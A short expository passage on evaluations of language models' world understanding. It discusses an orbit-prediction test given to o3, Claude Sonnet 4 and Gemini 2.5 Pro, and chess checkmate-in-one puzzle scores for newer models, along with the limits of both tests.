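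Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the orbit test to three commercial language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and the model had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the values only "outcomes", so the models had to guess that the values were forces before they could apply a law they could certainly have stated. The models failed to recognise when their knowledge applied, but the test covered only five solar systems, too few to show how common this failure is.

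Newer models are much better, at least at chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 96% and Gemini 3 Pro 84% on puzzles with a checkmate in one move, compared with 8% for the older Claude Haiku 3.5. A model needs a fairly accurate idea of the position to solve these puzzles. However, a puzzle is a much easier test of consistency than a long game against an opponent that searches for moves that provoke illegal replies. A model that finds a checkmate in a normal position can still have the same kind of gaps that Balogh and Jelasity found in unusual ones.
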